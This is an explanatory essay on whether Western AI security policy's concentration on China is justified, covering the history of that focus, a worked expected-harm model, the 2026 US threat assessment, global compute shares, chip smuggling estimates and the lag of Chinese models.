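# Is a focus on China in AI security policy justified when other governments could also misuse AI?

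## What the criticism says and how China became the main concern

AI security policy is the set of measures governments and companies use to try to stop hostile or reckless actors from doing serious harm with AI. These measures include export controls on advanced chips, protection of AI systems against theft, and limits on who may use the most capable systems. In the United States, and to a lesser degree elsewhere in the West, the people who write and analyse these measures have for years focused mainly on China. Critics object that many governments could obtain advanced AI and misuse it, including American allies and the governments of the countries where companies build it, and that a policy aimed at one state therefore leaves gaps. "Misuse" here means deliberate harm, not accidents or AI systems acting against the wishes of the people running them.

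How much the objection matters depends partly on how a government would get dangerous AI. It could build its own, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, takes money, skilled people and a great deal of compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI). It could steal a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, and run the model if it had enough compute. If the model is open-weight, the developer has already published the weights, and anyone may download them and run the model unsupervised. A government could also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities, or it could open an account with a commercial AI service. Specialists call the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors,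 by any route, proliferation.

Governments can write their defences as named-country rules or country-neutral rules. A named-country rule applies to a list of countries, as with a ban on selling a certain chip to buyers in China. A country-neutral rule could instead require every buyer of that chip, anywhere, to meet the same security standard. Choosing well between them requires a threat assessment, which is a structured judgement of which actors could do serious harm, how likely they are to do it and how bad it would be.

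### How concern settled on China

Two worries about AI developed in the late 2010s, and only one was about China from the start. That one, the American fear of losing an AI race to China, began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. US defence circles reacted at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored magazine article, and by 2019 the US defence secretary was citing Chinese ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

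The other line came from researchers who studied the dangers of AI itself. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, covered misuse in general rather than the conduct of one state. It also drew attention to how compute shapes what AI can do, which later made chips look like a convenient point of control.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, gave official backing to the first line of argument. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.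 Some of the people behind the controls had ties to both camps. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, names Jason Matheny as one of them. He had worked at the commission and had earlier researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

ChatGPT came out a month later, and another argument gained ground in Washington. The argument was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If that is right, it matters greatly which country is the closest competitor, and China was the only plausible candidate. Journalists who interviewed Biden's senior officials in January 2025 wrote that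 every background conversation came back to China.

The analyst Paul Triolo gives the best-known account of how the two lines merged. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he argues that an early concern with preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general "morphed" around 2021 and 2022 into a concern with China in particular. China was now seen both as an authoritarian state that could misuse AI and as a rival that could reach AGI first. Triolo points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised the idea of decisive strategic advantage years earlier, when discussing open and closed AI development rather than great-power rivalry. He also cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in 2017 that a US–China race could produce "safety catastrophes" and by late 2024 was urging limits on the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment so that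 democracies would stay ahead.

Triolo's account is plausible for the people he mainly has in mind, the researchers and AI companies who came to support chip controls out of concern for safety, but it fits the defence establishment badly. Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* reported that "China was on every tongue" at a National Security Commission conference in 2019, two years before the supposed shift. The defence establishment was already concerned about China in particular, rather than narrowing a general concern, and around 2021 the safety researchers gave it a new reason for that concern and a practical tool for acting on it. The Amodei example also supports Triolo's account less clearly than it seems to, because the view that changed was about racing, not about who might misuse AI. Triolo also writes as an observer and opponent of the policy, and he offers no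 count of documents or speeches from before and after the change.

### Three objections that often run together

The objection to the focus on China is about as old as the focus itself. At the same 2019 conference, Michèle Flournoy, a former US undersecretary of defence, called it a mistake to frame the competition with China as bilateral. She wanted Americans to think of a coalition of democracies facing an authoritarian state that was spreading its model. People sometimes read this as an early protest against singling China out, but her framing still treated China as the threat and the allies as safe. A present-day critic who worries about misuse by allied governments would find little support in it.

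Marjory Blumenthal of the research organisation RAND, who had advised President Obama on technology, told Axios, "We shouldn't only think about what China is doing." According to the reporter's paraphrase, she also said that smaller countries or non-state actors could cause havoc as AI became easier to get.

Critics since then have made at least three different claims, and it is worth keeping them apart because different evidence bears on each:

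- China is not the greatest threat.
- China is not the only serious threat.
- Measures against China do not protect against others.

Few people explicitly argue that China is not the greatest threat. Those who come closest question the idea of an AI race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace say that AI itself is winning the race. An article in Transformer gives supporting evidence, but it is not a neutral source, because it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. According to the article, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop it. Beijing has also made no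 concerted effort to centralise compute, which a state-led push for AGI would need.

That is decent evidence that China is not racing to build AGI, at least not officially. It is much weaker evidence that China is a smaller threat than other states, because governments can use AI for espionage, cyberattacks or surveillance without AGI, and none of these critics names another government as the greater danger.

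Blumenthal's claim that China is not the only serious threat is far easier to establish, because one other example is enough. Even people who want a harder line on Beijing accept it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) calls for strict export controls on Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. People still disagree about which other countries belong on the list, and in particular whether it should ever include a friendly government, which Dodge and Hochberg's does not.

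The claim about measures matters most for policy, and it doesn't depend on how threats are ranked. Even if China is the greatest threat, a ban on chip sales to China would do nothing about a buyer in a country the ban leaves out, whereas better security for a company's model weights would hinder a thief from anywhere. The claim is therefore true of some measures and false of others, and no general verdict on China can settle it. Triolo comes nearest to making it. He grants that the advocates of controlling compute may have been right to worry about terrorists and other non-state groups, but he calls it "misguided" to have applied the idea almost exclusively to one nation-state. He doesn't say that the controls do nothing about terrorists, however, and most of his essay concerns other things, chiefly the controls' downsides.

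### Do the analyses really concentrate on China?

All three claims rest on the assumption that Western analysis concentrates on China, and two published figures seem to conflict on this. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025), and Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in them. The government published the plan that July. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, found that China was "mentioned exactly twice" in it.

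Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A hand count of the two documents gives the following.

| Term | OpenAI's submission | The Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| "China" | 3 | 2 |
| "Chinese" | 2 | 3 |
| "PRC" (People's Republic of China) | 19 | 0 |
| "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) | 12 | 0 |
| "adversary" or "adversaries" | 1 | about 14 |
| Russia, Iran or North Korea | 0 | 0 |

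OpenAI's text and the plan use the word "China" itself almost equally often. The published figure of more than 30 mentions for OpenAI is correct only if abbreviations such as "CCP" are included, and the figure of two for the plan is correct only if the adjective "Chinese" is left out. Counted the same way, the totals are 36 in OpenAI's 15 pages and 5 in the plan's roughly 23, though the first is slightly high because a phrase such as "CCP-led China" counts twice. The difference is still large, but the ratio is about seven to one, roughly half of what the published figures suggest.

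The counts for the plan come from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents that omits the introduction. Including the introduction, which appears in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), would not change the counts because it mentions no rival country by name. It refers only to "malicious actors" and pledges to keep them from misusing or stealing American technology.

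OpenAI's proposals support the critics' premise more strongly than the number alone suggests. They mention other hostile states mainly as countries aligned with China. The company proposed sorting countries into three tiers for access to American AI and described the lowest as China "along with a small cohort of countries aligned with the CCP", although a later passage extends that tier to any country under a US arms embargo. Transformer also reports that OpenAI invoked China in every one of its proposals. This is true only if the opening summary and the detailed sections are counted together, because the summary of the export control proposal does not mention China, and neither does the detailed section on the government's own use of AI.

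The low count for the Action Plan misleads in the other direction, because the plan repeatedly refers to "adversaries" without naming a country, and readers took the word to mean China. A comparison of the American and Chinese plans in Just Security explains the term as "namely China". On the day the plan was published, Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described its aim as supremacy "in the race with China", a phrase that does not appear in the plan. These readers were very probably right about the intended meaning, but they inferred it, and the vaguer wording would let officials apply the same passages to other states.

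A document can also mention China without judging it dangerous. One of the Action Plan's two uses of "China" is about how fast the country has expanded its electricity grid. Many of OpenAI's 36 are about copyright, investment or market share, and treat China as a competitor. Only some are about harm that its government might do with AI, such as forcing the Chinese developer DeepSeek to tamper with its models. Counting mentions also misses measures that name no country. For example, the Action Plan would require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, whoever those customers are.

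Dodge and Hochberg counted for the opposite reason from the critics. They think the plan pays too little attention to China, especially to the political ends for which Beijing wants the technology. Their own article is a good example of what the critics describe. It discusses China throughout and mentions Iran and North Korea once, in the list of countries to which the United States should deny technology.

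A company's lobbying paper, a government strategy and a polemic against arms control all argue for a course of action rather than assess threats. Threat surveys seem to cover a wider range of actors, though the examples here are too few to prove it. *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*, by the security company TrendAI, examines how state-aligned hacking groups adopt AI in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. According to Verkkouutiset's *USA:n tiedustelun uhka-arvio nostaa tekoälyn suurimmaksi uhaksi* (2026), ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) treats AI as a force that shapes the threats from those four states and from terrorist groups. The assessment still ranks China as "the most capable competitor in this field", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026).

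## How a threat assessment weighs one government against many

Counting mentions of China shows how much attention analysts give it, but not whether that attention is justified. Judging that requires comparing China with every other government that might do harm, and analysts usually compare governments on four factors.

Capability is what a government could do with the people, money and equipment it has. Intent is what it wants to do, or would be willing to do if pressed. Access, which some analysts call opportunity, is whether it can get the dangerous technology, for example through a willing chip seller or an open-weight model. Consequence is how much harm would follow if it acted.

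Capability and access are hard to separate in the case of AI, because a state with few good engineers can still download a good model. It is simpler to merge them into one number, the chance that a government obtains a dangerous AI capability within some period. The expected harm from that government is then the chance that it obtains the capability, times the chance that it uses it harmfully, times the harm if it does. Adding up all the governments gives the total:

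E = p₁q₁h₁ + p₂q₂h₂ + … + pₙqₙhₙ

Here p is the chance that a government obtains the capability, q is the chance that it uses the capability harmfully once it has it, and h is the size of the harm. The terms are multiplied because a government with no access, or no willingness to do harm, adds nothing to the total, however high its other numbers are. "Expected" means a statistical average over all possible outcomes, not a forecast.

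### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. State A is powerful and fairly cautious. Ten weaker states are less likely to get the capability and would do less damage with it, but each is twice as likely as A to use it harmfully.

| | Chance of obtaining it | Chance of harmful use | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 |
| Each weaker state | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.4 |
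| All ten weaker states | | | | 4 |

Suppose the expected harm from all states' misuse of AI totals 9 units, with State A accounting for 5 and ten other states for the rest. A government can afford only one of two equally priced controls. A targeted control cuts State A's chance of obtaining a dangerous AI capability by 40% and doesn't affect the other states, so it reduces expected harm by 40% of 5, or 2. A general control cuts every state's chance by 15%, which reduces expected harm by 15% of 9, or 1.35. The targeted control prevents more expected harm, even though the ten other states are also dangerous. Critics of the focus on China therefore need to show more than the existence of other threats.

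The result depends on how much more effective the targeted control is against A. If it cuts A's access by a fraction t, it prevents 5t in expected harm. If the general control cuts everyone's access by a fraction g, it prevents 9g. The targeted control prevents more harm only if t is more than 9/5, or 1.8, times g. In general, this threshold is the total expected harm divided by the harm expected from the main threat. A targeted control would need to be only slightly more effective if State A accounted for 90% of the harm, but five times as effective if A accounted for 20%.

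Now suppose the weaker states' access doubles, perhaps because a developer publishes a strong model. Each then contributes 0.8, so together they contribute 8 and the total rises to 13. The targeted control now has to be more than 2.6 times as effective as the broad one to reduce the total by more. At 40% against 15% it barely does, with a reduction of 2 against 1.95. The case for concentrating on State A has almost gone, even though State A is as dangerous as before.

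Because of earlier effort, the next unit of effort may not do the most good against the largest threat. If, with the original numbers, the government has already applied the targeted control, A's expected harm is down to 3. A is still by far the largest single threat, since each of the others contributes only 0.4. But the easy measures against A are used up, and the next one would cut its access by only another 20%, reducing expected harm by 0.6. The general control would now reduce the total expected harm of 7 by 15%, or 1.05.

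### Where the method breaks down

The chance of harmful use, q, is the hardest number to estimate. Analysts can spot a data centre in satellite pictures and may find a shipment of chips in customs records, but they have no comparable way to see what a leader would do with them. They infer intent from past conduct, public statements, military doctrine and visible preparations. Any of these can mislead, since a government may bluff, hide its plans or not yet have decided.

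Small errors in estimating the chance of harmful use can change the decision. In the example, the targeted control is the better choice only if State A's chance of harmful use is above roughly 5%. If one analyst puts that chance at 10% and another at 4%, both would call harmful use unlikely, but they should choose different controls.

In the case of Taiwan, China's capability and intent suggest different levels of threat. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, reported in March 2026 that China's army was developing the means to seize the island, but judged that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) faulted the agencies for understating China's Taiwan strategy, a disagreement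 that outsiders can't settle by measuring China's military strength.

A single q for each government is also too crude, because a state may hack its rivals every day and never release a pathogen. ODNI reports that Russia's military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022, but expects Moscow to keep to the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unless the war changes significantly.

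A state's intent also changes in response to what other governments do. According to ODNI, adversary states probably keep offensive chemical and biological programmes partly because they believe the United States and its allies have such weapons. A control on AI could provoke a similar reaction. If the 40% cut in State A's access made A more hostile and raised its chance of harmful use from 10% to about 17%, the control would have no net benefit.

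Governments also change, sometimes faster than controls take effect. ODNI describes the Venezuelan government as willing to cooperate with Washington since the arrest of Nicolás Maduro, and the new Syrian government as still trying to establish control of its territory. It repeatedly qualifies its forecasts for Iran, whose supreme leader died in the American and Israeli attacks of February 2026, with some version of "if the regime survives". Whether a government is friendly or hostile, an estimate of its intent covers only the people now in office, and their successors will inherit its chips and any model weights it has copied.

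The sum assumes that each state acts alone, but one state may pass technology to another and so undermine a control on State A. If A's partners supply it in a quarter of the cases the control would otherwise have stopped, the saving falls from 2 to 1.5. Once that share reaches about a third, the general control does better, assuming that states can't get around it in the same way.

Sources disagree about how much US adversaries would help each other. H.R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser, told Congress of an "axis of hostile aggressor states" centred on China and Russia, according to IANS's *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn* (2026). ODNI is more sceptical, describing cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as limited and mostly between pairs of states, and saying that talk of "adversary alignment" overstates its depth. It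 still gives serious examples of cooperation. North Korea sent more than 11,000 troops to Russia, and China's exports of goods with both civilian and military uses help keep Russian arms production going. None of its examples involves one of the four countries giving another an AI system.

Rare disasters complicate the comparison more than any of these factors, because they can outweigh everything else in the total. Suppose that one harmful use in a thousand, by any state, ends in a catastrophe that adds 100,000 units of harm. That raises the average harm per use by 100 for every state. State A's expected harm rises from 5 to 10, and that of the ten weaker states rises from 4 to 24. The general control now prevents 5.1 units of expected harm, and the targeted one prevents 4. If only State A could cause such a catastrophe, the expected harm would be 10 for A and 4 for the rest, and the targeted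 control would be much better. The choice depends on who could cause a disaster that has never happened, and nobody has good data on that.

The assessment also depends on the kind of disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, from war between great powers and from a permanent authoritarian regime. Many actors might be capable of the first, but only great powers could fight the second. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They rate an American race for unilateral control of AI as low in misuse risk but high in the risk of war, and light regulation, much like today's, as high in misuse risk and middling for war. These ratings are judgements, but they show how a policy could make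 one kind of catastrophe less likely and another more likely.

Finally, deterrence lowers q for some states and some acts, and the act seems to matter more than the size of the state. ODNI expects American and allied forces to go on deterring North Korea, one of the poorest and most isolated states on its list. Yet North Korean hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, the intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard told a House committee (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). China has far more to lose, but Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report of September 2026, argue that the United States has no credible deterrent to Chinese hacking either. Hacking is probably harder to deter than invasion because the victim may not notice a hack for months, whereas it is obvious who launched an invasion.

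AI could make it even harder to retaliate against small states. Barnett and Scher discuss a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. One of their main worries is that this arrangement stays stable only if every country can see what the others are building. Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. Rivals would find it much harder to detect a government running a copied model on a modest number of machines.

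### The American assessment of March 2026

Congress requires ODNI to produce the Annual Threat Assessment. The 2026 edition covers "the most direct, serious threats to the U.S.", mainly over the following year. It gives no probabilities for AI misuse and no estimates of the harm, so nobody could calculate the sum from it. Readers can still compare its judgements on individual countries with the parts of the formula.

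| | AI section | Cyber section | Weapons of mass destruction section |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Most capable competitor; aims to replace the US as leader by 2030 | Most active and persistent threat | Expanding its nuclear forces; probably has chemical and biological capabilities |
| Russia | Not named | Persistent, advanced threat | Largest nuclear stockpile; has used nerve agents and battlefield chemicals |
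| Iran | Not named | Espionage and attacks, with past success against weak targets | Before the 2026 war, still intended to research biological agents for offensive use |
| North Korea | Not named | Sophisticated and agile; financial crime brings in at least $1 billion a year | Expanding its nuclear arsenal; might use chemical weapons in a conflict |
| Pakistan and India | Not named | Not named | Developing longer-range nuclear delivery systems |

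China comes first for AI and for cyber. On weapons the order is less clear, and Russia has the worst record of actual use.

The AI ranking rests on China's large pool of talent, its data, its government funding and its partnerships abroad. These all affect the chance that China has the capability. The AI section contains almost nothing on the chance that China would use it for harm, because ODNI doesn't state there what harm it expects Beijing to do with AI. The ranking may well be right about China's strength, but it isn't a finding that China is the government most likely to misuse AI.

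A reader could reach that finding by combining the AI section with the cyber section, which has much stronger evidence of hostile intent. ODNI doesn't make that connection in writing, and neither the cyber section nor the weapons section mentions AI. Press accounts that present AI as a force behind all the threats, such as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), therefore go further than the text. ODNI mentions AI a handful of times outside the AI section, and China is the only one of the four hostile states whose AI ambitions it discusses.

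When Gabbard presented the assessment to the House committee, she said that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. She gave the example of an extortion campaign in August 2025 whose targets included governments, health services and religious institutions. She attributed it to "cyber actors" and named no country. Defense One, reporting on her appearance before the Senate a day earlier, called the same campaign "China-run". Her House statement doesn't support that label, and it gives no reason to count the case as evidence about Beijing.

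Earlier editions covered intent in more detail. According to the 2025 assessment, China's army most likely planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate personas, as reported in Garowe Online's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. The 2024 edition, which Defense One compared with later ones, warned that governments would probably use generative AI for transnational repression, the intimidation of critics who live abroad. The 2026 edition barely mentioned AI's role in disinformation, election interference and the spread of autocracy.

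Defense One found no sign that the activity had stopped. It pointed instead to the Trump administration and the Republican Party, which had spent two years dismantling efforts against misinformation. The timing fits a political explanation, though it doesn't prove one. Either way, the assessment no longer counts this kind of harm for any country. That makes the case against China look weaker than it did in 2025 and hides any other government that uses AI in the same way.

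The case for ranking China first in the cyber section is stronger than ODNI's public text shows. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) considers it a significant omission that ODNI never mentions Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, security specialists' names for two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure. ODNI offers policymakers further information in classified form, so the published document probably doesn't contain the agencies' best evidence. Canada's signals intelligence agency also calls China the greatest danger to its country's cybersecurity, according to TRT World's *Canada labels India as cyber threat amid worsening diplomatic rift*. This supports ODNI's ranking, but Canada and the United States share so much intelligence that their judgements are not fully independent.

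### Governments that the American list leaves out

ODNI assesses threats to the United States, so h in the formula counts harm to Americans and American interests. A government that might badly hurt its neighbours or its own citizens can therefore score close to zero.

In the military section, ODNI names Egypt, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as examples of states that use lethal aid, proxy forces or their own militaries to undermine rivals or tilt nearby conflicts. An analyst working for one of those rivals would treat that as strong evidence of intent. Yet none of the five appears in the AI section or in the cyber section's list of threats. ODNI also notes that Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks during their twelve-day war in 2025. That is evidence of considerable Israeli capability, but ODNI has no reason to list Israel as a cyber threat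 to the United States.

This is reasonable in a document meant to warn Congress about dangers to Americans. It becomes a problem when people use the document to answer a wider question, such as which governments might misuse advanced AI against anyone.

Other governments draw up different lists in their threat assessments. Canada's 2024 cyber assessment named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as the American one does, and added India for the first time. The agency that wrote it judged that Indian state hackers were probably spying on Canadian government networks, TRT World reported, and that the state of relations between the two countries would very likely drive more such activity. Canada had by then accused the Indian government of involvement in the murder of a Sikh Canadian. The American assessment mentions India several times, in connection with drug ingredients, missiles and the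 danger of war with Pakistan, but not as a cyber threat.

Denmark went further and included the United States. Most of the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) covers the familiar subjects of Russia's hybrid war against NATO, competition in the Arctic, China's ambitions and Islamist terrorism. But it also warns that Washington "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies", as translated in High North News' *Denmark Sees US As Potential Security Concern*. Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen of the Royal Danish Defence College told ArcticToday that this was "almost a seismic shift", because earlier editions had always focused on Russia and China.

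The published accounts of the Danish warning concern tariffs, military force and pressure in the Arctic rather than AI. The closest the warning comes to AI is a remark, quoted by ArcticToday, that the United States now uses its technological power as a political instrument. The report is evidence of how quickly an ally's estimate of intent can change, but it would be wrong to cite it as a finding that Washington is likely to misuse AI against Denmark.

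Agencies in the United States, Canada and Denmark all treat China and Russia as threats, so the American focus isn't simply a product of an American point of view. Their lists differ on friendly states, and Canada and Denmark each added the friendly state that their own government had recently fallen out with.

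## Which governments can build the most capable AI

The strongest argument for focusing on China is its resources, which are also the basis of ODNI's ranking. Outside the United States, only China has chips, electricity, money and skilled staff on the scale that frontier AI requires. If a government had to build a dangerous model itself, nearly every other country's chance of obtaining one in the next year or two (p in the formula above) would be close to zero.

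### Who has the compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used American chip) that would do the same number of calculations per second. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world has about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Most published figures on national shares come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centres and models. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the bank MUFG, gives a similar split, but it uses Epoch's data, so it isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the latest shares, from October 2026, which are based on customs records and Chinese production data.

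| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of AI computing clusters | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| MUFG, 2025–26 | Frontier AI compute | 75% | 15% | up to 10% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

In the October 2026 count, all the other countries together received nearly twice as much compute as China. This is weaker support for the critics than it appears, because Epoch AI counts chips by the country they end up in. A data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if an American company owns it or a Chinese company rents it. Each of these other countries also has far less compute than China. Europe as a whole has about 5%, and Epoch AI describes Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in conventional supercomputing, as marginal.

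The American share of new compute is also rising. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures.

The US government itself owns hardly any AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the government would have to hire, persuade or compel them before it could run its own project. The United States also couldn't manage alone, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch estimates that a shock to chip supplies would hit China 2.7 times as hard as it would hit the United States.

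The size of the American lead in AI spending depends on the measure. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The market commentator Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, puts the Chinese figure at $12.4 billion, a 23-fold gap, but notes that Chinese state investment funds complicate the comparison. Spending on data centres and equipment is probably a better guide. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of about $764 billion for five American companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones, a ratio of 7.5 to one, which is close to the ratio in compute.

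China does better on researchers and electricity. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on global problems, reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. China also has plenty of electricity. *Why America Wins*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, accepts that this is a big advantage but points out that a country needs electricity for AI only once it has chips to run.

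### How China gets its chips

China cannot yet make enough AI chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects a similar decline, from 5% of Nvidia's AI compute in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, a gap of about a hundredfold in computing output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia today has 7% of the capacity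 of the largest American one.

Chinese companies buy American chips where they legally can, and they also smuggle and rent them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the smuggling. It calculates the amount smuggled in two ways, once from chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers and once from chips on sale in the Chinese grey market.

They based the first estimate on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. The analysts then adjusted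 for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. For the second estimate, they multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the likely sales of each. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000.

Combining the two, they estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute at the time. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The analysts assumed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

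The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, but Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

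The public evidence on Russia's AI chips comes from individual cases, with no estimate of the total. In the best-known case, Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers with advanced AI chips to Russia in five months. At eight chips a server, that is nearly 9,000 chips, or roughly 1% of Epoch's median estimate for China. That many chips would be useful for running models, but far too few to compete at the frontier.

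Renting compute abroad has generally been legal, and it may now matter more than smuggling. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) that about a fifth of China's compute is in rented data centres abroad. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

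Estimates of China's total are less settled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. Later that year, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated 4.6 million, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* from the Russian technology site ServerNews. The same article says IFP forecast 8.8 million for 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips. IFP made that forecast before Washington moved in November to restrict overseas rentals to Chinese companies.

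China's dependence on American technology strengthens the case for focusing on China, because controls can restrict its access to that technology. But the controls work only as well as customs officers and cloud companies in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere enforce them.

### How far other countries' models trail

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. IFP and 80,000 Hours both put the lag in late 2026 at about six and a half months. Epoch AI also published a figure of four months in May 2026, but that figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country.

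Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which Caixin Global reported as near parity. The number comes from Arena, a website where people compare two answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. Under the standard formula, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, but a model can write answers people like and still be much worse at finding flaws in software.

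A model's hacking skill matters more for security than its popularity. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest American models. This result covers only one model and one kind of task, so it doesn't establish how far Chinese models lag overall, but it suggests that a combined score can hide larger gaps in the abilities that worry governments most.

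China's lag is shorter than expected from the gap in compute. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, and calculates that this alone should give it a lead of 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference mainly to the distillation of American models. If progress is steady, a fourfold advantage in compute is worth six and a half months, so Chinese developers would be gaining about as much from distillation as from quadrupling their compute.

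The rest of the world is much further from the frontier. MUFG lists 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from Britain. Stanford evidently uses a stricter standard and counts only 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models, but the ratio is about the same. Model counts overstate how close the smaller countries are, because a large model takes far more compute than a small one. Poleg, a writer on technology and economics, added up the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch's database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

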